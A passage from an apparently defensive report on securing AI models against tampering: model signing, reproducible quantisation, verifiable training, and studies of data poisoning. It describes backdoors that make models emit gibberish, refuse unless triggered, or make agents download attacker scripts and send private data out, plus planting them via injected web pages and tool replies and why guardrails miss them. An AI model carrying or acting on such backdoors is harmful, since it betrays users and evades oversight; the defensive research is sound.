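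If a model's signature covers every file in its folder, adding a record later, such as a test report, invalidates the signature. ralphbean (2025), a contributor to the signing tool on GitHub, proposed leaving files that hold such records out of the model's signature by default, since each has its own signature. ralphbean had also pointed out that signatures, build records and bills of materials can all take the same technical form, so one program could check them all.

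### When someone changes the model

Once a firm fine-tunes a base model, the builder's signature no longer matches. It shouldn't match, because the builder never vouched for the new weights. Merging combines two or more models into one, for example by averaging their weights, and produces a model that none of the original publishers signed. Quantising is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, but it also breaks the signature because it replaces the stored numbers. With an adapter, the base model keeps its signature and only the adapter needs a new one.

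The repair is a new signed statement that names both the result and what went into it. For the fictitious firm, the chain might look like this:

1. The builder signs the base model, whose hash is h₀.
2. The firm signs a statement that it made the model with hash h₁ by fine-tuning h₀ on a dataset with hash d.
3. The firm signs another statement that it made the file with hash h₂ by quantising h₁ with a particular tool and settings.

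A customer who receives the final file can follow the hashes back to the builder. If the base model later turns out to be poisoned, the customer can see that their copy descends from it. But the customer still has to trust the firm's claim that h₂ came from h₁. A dishonest firm or hub volunteer could quantise a different model and sign the same statement.

Anyone with the original weights can check a quantised model by repeating the quantisation and seeing whether the hashes match. Debian, a version of Linux, already does this for ordinary software, and its tests can rebuild over 96% of its packages byte for byte. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked at whether the same would work for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 came with a complete enough record of how the publisher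 had made the file to repeat the step. Liu and Tsai could locate the source weights and any calibration data for up to 148 of them, but none had a full description of the software build that did the quantising. Nineteen model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, but none named the compiler or its settings.

A compiler setting can change the file that quantising a model produces. Quantising involves many calculations of the form a × b + c, and the compiler decides whether the computer rounds once, at the end, or twice, after each operation. The difference is tiny, but it sometimes changes the scaling factor chosen for a whole block of weights, and therefore the file.

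Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one publisher. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven on ordinary PC processors when they added the rounding setting and the precision the publisher had used for each part of the model. The precision has to be listed by part because a "4-bit" file usually keeps some parts at higher precision. They also found that the publisher has to supply the calibration data. When they recalculated it from the same text, it came out slightly different, and 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the resulting file changed.

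Most of this is easy to fix for new files. A single compiler option made the results identical on the two kinds of processor tested, without measurably worsening the model's predictions. As of September 2026, llama.cpp didn't turn this option on by default. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model signs a manifest of the source weights, settings, calibration data, software build, tokenizer and template. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the quantisation and post their results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves.

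Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering might hide among ordinary rounding differences if a buyer accepted an approximate match. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small random changes before their test could tell the file from an untampered one. Well-chosen changes can have more effect than random ones, which do little. By slightly adjusting the weights for a single word, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. This worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

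Rebuilding only a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. If a buyer checks a share s of the blocks and the attacker has altered m of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

Checking 1% of the blocks would have about a 63% chance of catching an attacker who had altered a hundred of them, but only about a 10% chance if the attacker had altered ten. An exact rebuild of the whole file catches the attacker in both cases.

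If the fictitious firm quantises the model itself, it should record the tool version, compiler settings, precision choices and calibration file, because its customers have as much reason to doubt its work as it has to doubt a volunteer's. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat than quantisation because it takes far more computing and small numerical differences can grow over thousands of steps.

### A backdoored model with a valid signature

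A signature proves who published a particular file, but it is no evidence that the file is harmless. Paxton-Fear could have signed her poisoned coding model under her own name, and it would have passed every check described so far.

A publisher can sign a poisoned model in good faith, not knowing that the training data contained poisoned web pages. Something similar can happen with ordinary software. In the SolarWinds attack, by most accounts, intruders tampered with the company's build system and SolarWinds itself signed the result, although CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what can follow when signing keys leak.

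Every signed statement in a chain can also be true and the final product still be backdoored. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after they are quantised. The person who quantises such a model does nothing wrong, and anyone who repeats the step gets the same file. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the published code for one such method, *Mind the Gap*, on a small model and didn't get a working attack, so the attack may not be easy to carry out. The firm should still test the quantised version it ships as well as the original.

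Google (2025) is more optimistic about signing. In a post on its security blog, it diagrams the places where someone could compromise a model and says signing could prevent most of these compromises. This is fair for tampering after the publisher signs. For example, if the base model's builder had signed it before the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the firm could check a copy downloaded afterwards even if it had saved no hashes of its own. Signing doesn't protect against poisoned data or a malicious builder, but it does leave a record of who was responsible.

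Even a harmless model can produce harmful output if someone alters the software around it. You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, showed this with Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. These models start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. In the simplest setting, the result depends only on the weights θ, the starting noise z and the user's prompt c:

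x = f_θ(z, c)

The researchers replaced the function that supplies the noise and left the weights unchanged. An attacker could do the same through a bad Python package, a tampered container image or a script in a model repository. In all 100 trials where the attacker had guessed the user's prompt, the model produced exactly the picture the attacker had prepared. With other prompts, the pictures only moved towards the attacker's choice. The model file was identical to the official release, so a signature check on it would have passed.

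You et al. overstate the case when they call the attack "inherently undetectable". The malicious code is still in a package, image or script, which a firm can check in the same way as a model. The firm could also rerun the generation on a clean machine with the same random seed and compare the two pictures. The remedy You et al. propose feeds the model noise from a quantum random number generator, bypassing the compromised function. An ordinary generator from a trusted source would probably work as well if it also bypassed that function.

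The fictitious firm's assistant generates text, so this exact attack doesn't apply, but the assistant also depends on libraries and a serving program that could change what customers see. Some projects already make such software easier to check. ONNX, the project behind the ONNX model format, publishes its Python library with signed statements that let users confirm that the project's build system made the package and that nobody has changed it since. The firm should verify the software on its servers as carefully as the model.

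### Who signs and who checks

The best count of signatures on models is from 2023, before OMS existed. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024) examined about 100,000 Hugging Face repositories, each with at least five saved changes. The repositories received 2.02 million changes in 2023. Publishers signed about 1,240 of those changes, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of the signatures as valid, or roughly one valid signature for every 6,800 changes. The signatures covered individual changes rather than whole models, so even a valid one might have left most of a repository unsigned.

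| Registry | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures, as a share of those signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages), where signing is compulsory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The comparison suggests that registry rules and good tools would improve signing. The rules had a large effect on how often people signed, while well-known attacks and new government guidance had no measurable effect. Good tools mattered more for the quality of signatures. The researchers found no invalid signatures on Docker Hub, where software handles most of the signing process. A rule alone isn't enough, since Maven Central requires signatures but more than a quarter of them were unusable, mostly because keys had expired or were missing.

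Some large publishers have since started signing their models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS specification, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting the standard. But nobody seems to have published a newer count for Hugging Face, where the fictitious firm gets its model, or any figure for how many users verify signatures.

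Hubs can make verification easier by checking signatures for users. OpenSSF describes a hub that checks each model's signature and displays a "signed" status, while letting users repeat the check. Anyone who relies on the status is trusting the hub, and an intruder with enough access could change the status along with the model. CoSAI says buyers should verify the signature themselves even if the hub already has.

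The firm will probably find that its chosen base model has no signature. It can still sign the whole inspected folder, including the template, with its own key. Every server can then confirm, before loading the model, that the files are the ones the engineers approved, although this signature won't establish where the model came from.

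## Verifying claims about how a model was trained

A signed build record lists the base model and dataset used to build the fictitious firm's coding model, but a customer has to check the training itself to know whether the record is true. The firm has the same problem if it sends its dataset to a fine-tuning service and gets back weights.

| Method | Whom the checker must trust | Main cost | Scale in published tests |
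|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the whole training | Nobody else, or one honest auditor | At least as much computing as the original run | 117 million parameters |
| Replaying a sample of logged segments | Whoever does the replaying | Part of the run, plus slower training and stored checkpoints | 14 billion parameters, training only an adapter |
| Attestation by secure hardware | The chip maker, the machine's operator and the attested program | Small for running models, less certain for training | 8 and 70 billion parameters, but running models rather than training them |
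| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that encodes the training | Heavy computing for the trainer, very little for the checker | About 10 million parameters for full training; language models when the proof covers less |

### Repeating the training

The most direct check is to rerun the training with the same data, code, settings and random seed, then compare hashes of the weights. If they match, the checker doesn't have to trust the trainer's account. This may be practical for a fine-tuning run of a few hours, but not for a base model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

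The hashes usually differ even when everyone is honest. As with quantisation, the cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU split it differently, so the results differ slightly. These differences grow from one training step to the next. Most machine learning software has a deterministic mode, but it makes a run repeatable only on the same kind of machine. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same software, seed and deterministic settings on three types of GPU and still got three different models.

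To remedy this, they calculate in 64-bit precision and round each intermediate result to 32 bits. This nearly always removes the difference, but occasionally two machines get results on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in the close cases, and the auditor copies those choices. With this log, the researchers exactly reproduced the training of an image network with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The language model's log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries.

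If the final hashes differ, the two sides can find where their training runs first diverged by comparing hashes of saved checkpoints, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then has to rerun only one short stretch of training. A client who hires several auditors needs only one of them to be honest. A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer too few choices to plant a particular backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to later work.

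Another approach is to make every machine calculate in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn trained this way on 48 GPUs for about four weeks. Gensyn released the dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can rerun a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get identical bits. This method made training about five times slower than with optimised PyTorch. Partly for that reason, the model saw about a tenth as much text as a comparable one and scores worse on benchmarks.

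No volunteer could repeat the whole training run, so Gensyn wants many people to check a few steps each. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, replaying a typical step would take one data-centre GPU about 15 minutes. There are about 81,000 steps, and volunteers who chose at random would need roughly 960,000 replays to cover them all, because they would often repeat each other's work. A shared list of unchecked steps would avoid most of this repetition, but everyone would have to trust the volunteers who mark steps as checked.

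### Replaying a sample of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking only parts of a run. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model, and to catch faulty work when several machines share the training. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and a record of which examples went into each step. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result W′ with the saved weights W. The segment passes if

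d(W′, W) < δ

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance for rounding differences.

A forger can exploit that tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues produced false records that passed the check and took much less computation than honest training. They also found that a forger could influence which segments got checked, because the original scheme picked those with the largest weight changes. They concluded that nobody can make such checks provably secure without a better theory of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed the problem as unsolved, and *PoLO* (2025) notes that newer schemes built on logging and replay have inherited the weakness.

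Choi and colleagues turned the question from how much work the trainer did to which data it used. In their scheme, the trainer has to compute the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a short random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of the data changes both, so a forger can't tailor an example to a particular point in the training run.

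They also use the fact that a model does slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it hasn't. A checker can measure this at every checkpoint with 1% of the data, and the new tests add about 1.3% to the run's computation. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, this measurement exposed records that joined two separate runs and records that listed data the trainer had skipped. It can't expose secret extra data, because the checker doesn't know which examples to try. Replaying the right segment of training can expose that data if the addition is large enough to stand out from rounding noise. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors, which may need only a small amount of extra data or a slight change to the weights.

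How likely is a checker to pick the right segment? Suppose m of N segments are false, and the checker replays s of them at random. If replaying a false segment always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − m, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 1,000 segments and 50 replays, the checker catches a single false segment 5% of the time and at least one of twenty about 64.5% of the time. To reach 95%, the checker would have to replay about 138 segments if twenty were false, but 950 if only one was.

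An attacker may need only one dishonest segment to plant a backdoor. After that segment, the trainer can continue honestly from the altered weights, and every later segment will replay correctly. The odds above also assume that the trainer can't change the log after learning which segments the checker has chosen. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore has the trainer publish hashes that fix all the records before the checker randomly chooses segments.

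Their system favors steps where the reported loss or weight change looks unusual, so it can take fewer picks to catch cheating than a purely random draw. In one test, five of 100 steps used four times the agreed learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those steps, the auditor needed 12 picks instead of 37, and the audit took 49% less time. When the trainer had skipped five updates instead, those steps didn't look unusual, so the auditor needed 46 picks and the audit took 38% longer than a purely random one. The researchers calculated these numbers knowing where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A trainer can also report smoother figures to avoid attention.

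Checking a tenth of the steps can take much more than a tenth of the training time. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor picked ten of the 100 steps to check and found a falsified record at the eighth. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, because the auditor had to start each replay from an earlier checkpoint.

Xia and colleagues didn't need a tolerance for rounding because they used the same type of GPU and the same software for training and replay. All 2,100 steps they replayed on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters matched exactly. Recording the run this way slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. They trained only an adapter, so each checkpoint took about 61 megabytes, and a thousand would fit on a laptop. If the fictitious firm retrained all the weights of its own model, a thousand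 checkpoints would need 16 terabytes for the weights, plus space for the optimiser's internal state, which an exact replay also requires.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) save a compact fingerprint of the weights after every step and replay occasional steps during training. This lengthened training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion parameters. But the program that keeps the record runs on the trainer's own machine. Although it is disguised to make tampering difficult, a customer has to assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it, which is a strong assumption about someone who controls the machine. Liu and Sharma's formal proof relies instead on a stronger cryptographic mechanism.

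### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can isolate a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It allows a check without any replay:

1. The chip hashes the training software as it loads.
2. The software hashes the dataset, base model and settings, then trains the model.
3. The enclave signs those hashes, together with a hash of the finished weights, using a key that traces back to the chip maker.
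4. The customer checks the signature and compares the software's hash with that of code somebody has reviewed.

*Laminator* (2024) describes a signed "proof of training" of this kind. Training a large model also needs GPUs, and Nvidia has extended the protection to some of its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the customer then verifies one report on the software in the main processor's enclave and another on the GPU, and that the hardware encrypts traffic between the enclave and the GPU.

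The customer has to trust the chip maker and, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the cloud company that guards the machines against physical attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Nvidia didn't claim its version could withstand sophisticated tampering. Srivastava and colleagues add that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the trainer rents the hardware from an independent company than when it keeps the hardware in its own server room.

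Encrypting traffic between the processor and GPU slows the running of an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and of a 70-billion-parameter model by almost nothing. Training could slow down more, because training large models on many GPUs involves a lot of traffic between them. *Atlas* (2025), a framework that uses hardware enclaves to record a model's history, left training across several enclaves to future work.

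Older GPUs don't have this protection, and running all of the training in a main processor's enclave is often too slow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model's state in the enclave, sending the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and rechecking some of its results at random. This makes older hardware usable, but rare cheating is again hard to catch with a small sample.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

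A fine-tuning service may not want to show anyone its weights, and its client may not want an auditor to read the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing its inputs. The trainer first publishes commitments to the data and weights, which hide the values but prevent the trainer from changing them later. Software then translates each training step into a long list of equations, and the trainer computes a proof that the committed values satisfy all of them.

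The checker needs to trust only the cryptography and the translation into equations, not an auditor or a chip maker. If the translation leaves out a condition, the trainer may be able to cheat and still produce a valid proof.

The trainer has to do the extra work. Additions and multiplications are easy to translate, but neural networks also contain steps such as replacing every negative number with zero. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) designed a special proof for that step and said they knew of no earlier system that could handle networks with millions of parameters. Most early work covered much simpler models such as decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

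*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step of a small image network. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for what appears to be the same system, on a network with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. Their method took six seconds to train and audit a comparable step, but it reveals everything to the auditor.

Training only an adapter leaves much less to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a proving time of about 17 seconds per step for a small adapter. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about two days. Checking the combined proof took 0.13 seconds on a laptop. *zkLLMPoT* saves more work by certifying the outcome of training instead of each step. This allows much larger models but gives weaker evidence about what the trainer did during training.

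### When the poison is in the declared dataset

Suppose that one of the fictitious firm's engineers has copied some poisoned public code into the fine-tuning data. The firm hashes the poisoned dataset and sends it to an honest training service. A rerun produces the same weights, with the same backdoor. Every segment replays correctly, the enclave signs true hashes, and the zero-knowledge proof is valid. Xia and colleagues explicitly say that their audit cannot catch this case.

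An auditor can be certain which text went into training, but not which biases the model learned from it, because nobody has read 400 billion tokens and worked out their effect on the model. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but they overstate its value when they say it makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The audit would also miss a hidden behaviour in the base model, since the checks only confirm that the fine-tuning started from that model.

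Verification takes away some of an attacker's best options. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed require someone to edit the weights or skew the random numbers used in training. Rerunning the entire training process with reviewed code would expose the edit, and computing the seed from the dataset leaves a dishonest trainer little control over the random numbers. This mostly limits the attacker to poisoning the declared data. Kaneko's proof suggests that a defender with enough examples of the trigger could work out the rule behind a backdoor planted this way.

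Verification also ties the weights to one fixed dataset that people can search later. If researchers report next year that a public code repository was poisoned, the firm can search the data for that repository's files. Without verification, finding none would mean little, because a dishonest training service could have added files that weren't on the list. Liu and Sharma designed their records so that a checker can test whether a particular sample was part of the training. Hashes find only exact matches, however, so the firm should also keep the dataset itself.

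The firm probably can't do any of this for its base model, because most builders of open-weight models don't publish their training data. When it fine-tunes the model itself, it can save the dataset, the data order and the checkpoints, which take up little space if it trains only an adapter. If someone later discovers a trigger, the engineers can test it on the checkpoints to find out when the behaviour appeared. With a thousand checkpoints, a binary search would take about ten tests, provided the behaviour persisted once the model had learned it. The engineers could then start by reading the examples used between the last checkpoint without the behaviour and the first one with it.

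## Vetting the data used for training and fine-tuning

Proving that a training run used a particular dataset doesn't help much if the dataset is poisoned. The fictitious firm fine-tunes its assistant on about 10,000 examples of a request and a good answer, which its engineers made from the firm's own code. The engineers need to know where each example came from and remove any that nobody can vouch for. The fewer bad examples it takes to plant a backdoor, the stricter they have to be.

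### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with a fixed number of poisoned documents and found that the number needed for an attack barely changes as the training dataset grows. Earlier research measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. This made large models seem fairly safe, because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

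The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained a model three times for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

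Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so a model that learned from them would produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for nonsense:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability of each token given those before it. A rise of 50 in perplexity meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

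| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the attack worked about equally well. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may be why the extra clean text didn't weaken the attack.

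The researchers found the same result for a different behaviour in an experiment that needed less compute. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether those made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The backdoor slowly weakened when they then trained the model on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The rate varied with how they had spaced the poisoned examples, but they had only three cases and drew no rule from them.

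### Fine-tuning takes fewer still

The results closest to the firm's situation come from Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Going from 1,000 clean examples to 100,000 made little difference. They fitted this formula to the attack success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

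ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how little they change with dataset size. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, the German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

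An attack's success also depends on the training settings and the order of the data. In the smallest of those datasets, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. When Llama's fine-tuning began with the poisoned examples and continued with only clean ones, attack success fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

About 100 examples of German questions answered in English brought the GPT-3.5 backdoor below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. These results are less encouraging for the fictitious firm, which wouldn't know which behaviour to train against. The researchers knew that unwanted German was the problem and trained directly against it.

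### Whether 250 is enough for something worse

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Gibberish output is less harmful than data theft, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

The closest thing to a test is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), in which Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the first training stage, and all later stages were clean. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. The trigger was either a rare string or a file path containing a particular company's name, which a victim at that company might well type anyway.

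| Parameters | Attack success, company name in a path | Attack success, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, since a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. An agent could score 92.7% while obeying the trigger in as few as 8% of single attempts. That rate would still be serious for an agent that handles thousands of requests.

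The run most relevant to the 250-document question used far less poison, 2,500 documents with the rare string. The largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting 32 attempts at each. This was a single run, and another with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the results are noisy. The 2,500 documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore planted the gibberish backdoor reliably but the command backdoor hardly at all. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but 250 documents looks like a poor guide to how much poison more complicated behaviour requires.

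Researchers also disagree about whether larger models retain more of the poisoning after clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite with poison that taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training data shifted preferences by about 20 percentage points at every model size. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of that shift in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in the two largest models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

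The most likely explanation is that the poison differed. Ordinary fine-tuning can change an opinion about cars because that opinion affects ordinary answers, but it never activates a rule that depends on a rare trigger. The firm therefore shouldn't rely on its own clean fine-tuning to remove whatever the base model learned.

### Agents that learn from recorded work

Firms often train agents on recordings of a person or a stronger model doing the job. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor at three points in that process. They used two standard tests, in which agents serve a shop's customers with software tools or carry out tasks on websites. In both, the backdoor's trigger made the agent send private information to an outside server.

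| Where the poison entered | Test | Share of poison | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning dataset | Shop | 5% | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| The fine-tuning dataset | Websites | 25% | 100% | 17.0% |
| The base model, before clean fine-tuning | Shop | 50% | Over 90% | Rose at first |
| The base model, before clean fine-tuning | Websites | 25% | 100% | Rose at first |
| Tools the stronger model used while recording | Shop | 5% | 100% | 43.8% |
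| Web pages it visited while recording | Websites | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% |

Attacks needed much less poison when it was added directly to the dataset. In the shop test, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 had no effect and 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, but 100 produced 97%. On websites, the backdoor first appeared at 225 examples, and its success rate reached 99% at 454. Because the threshold is so steep, removing even a fifth of the poison could sometimes defeat an attack, but the defender can't tell where the threshold is or how much poison there was to start with.

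The poisoned agents look successful to anyone who counts only completed tasks. Before fine-tuning, the shop agent completed 22.6% of tasks and the website agent 0.6%. A cleanly trained shop agent completed 41.7%, against 35.4% for the poisoned one in the table's top row, so Boisvert and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say poisoned agents match clean ones. The gap could be due to chance, though, and few firms would have a clean version for comparison. Further training that rewarded only completed tasks raised the completion rate to 45.3% and left attack success at 99.6%.

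The last two rows of the table describe the newest threat, in which the attacker poisons the training data without editing the dataset. The attacker hid instructions in a web page or a tool's reply, the stronger model followed them while its actions were being recorded, and the agent learned from the recording. The same instructions later served as the trigger. Before the agent trained on the recordings, those instructions had worked on it only 17% of the time in the shop test and 41% on websites, so ordinary prompt injection alone does not explain the attack's later success.

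The researchers then ran four off-the-shelf guardrail models, which flag unsafe content, over the poisoned data. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples caught and, in brackets, the share of clean examples wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Poisoned dataset, websites | Poisoned dataset, shop | Poisoned pages | Poisoned tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% (0.1%) | 0% (0.9%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.9%) |
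| AprielGuard | 3.2% (0.6%) | 4.3% (6.3%) | 69.3% (0%) | 9.7% (6.5%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% (0.8%) | 0% (0.2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.4%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% (9.3%) | 7.8% (51.8%) | 6.6% (6.0%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |

AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate was the only good result. At that rate, it would still have left about 381 of the 1,242 poisoned recordings in the training data, well above the 225 at which the backdoor first appeared. GPT-OSS-Safeguard mostly flagged the addresses and card numbers that any shop handles. Guardrails evaluate one step at a time, but whether sending data to a server is wrong depends on whether the customer's request called for it.

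The fictitious firm would face this threat if it recorded a stronger model at work on public code repositories. Its engineers might do better with a cruder check than a guardrail, such as listing every outside address in the recorded actions and discarding any recording that contacts one they don't recognise. This check would probably have exposed the data theft in these tests, since the data went to an address the attacker chose. It wouldn't help if the data left through a service the firm had approved, such as email.

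### From Wikipedia edits to web comments

The firm can't vet its base model's training data, but it helps to know how poison could get there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), the standard reference, describes two attacks. Split-view poisoning, the expired-domain attack mentioned earlier, works because some datasets are fixed lists of web addresses whose pages can change. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the site's official snapshot copies it. The snapshot visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could predict to within a minute when it would copy a given article, and a later correction would come too late for that snapshot.

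Both attacks target a few known sources. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could poison other web pages by posting comments, and whether those comments would survive the processing that turns pages into training data. They inserted the poison into saved copies of pages rather than live sites.

Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and filters for format, language and quality let 5.5% of those through. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

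0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which automated posting could do. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out moderation and spam protection that saved pages don't show. The same analysis ruled out advertisements because the extraction software doesn't keep their text.

The threat has changed since 2023. Attackers no longer seem to need to poison more data when the model is larger, at least for simple backdoors, and they may not need to poison a well-known source. Agents that learn from their own browsing also give attackers a route that checks on published datasets wouldn't cover.

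### What reading a sample can find

Could people just read some of the data? Suppose m of N documents contain poison, an auditor reads n at random, and the auditor recognises a poisoned document with probability r. The chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − r × n/N)^m

The largest models in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if each is assumed to be 1,000 tokens long. An auditor who reads a random sample of 100,000, and recognizes every poisoned document in it, has about a 9% chance of finding at least one of the 250. At a minute per document, the reading takes around 42 working weeks. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which would take about 25 years.

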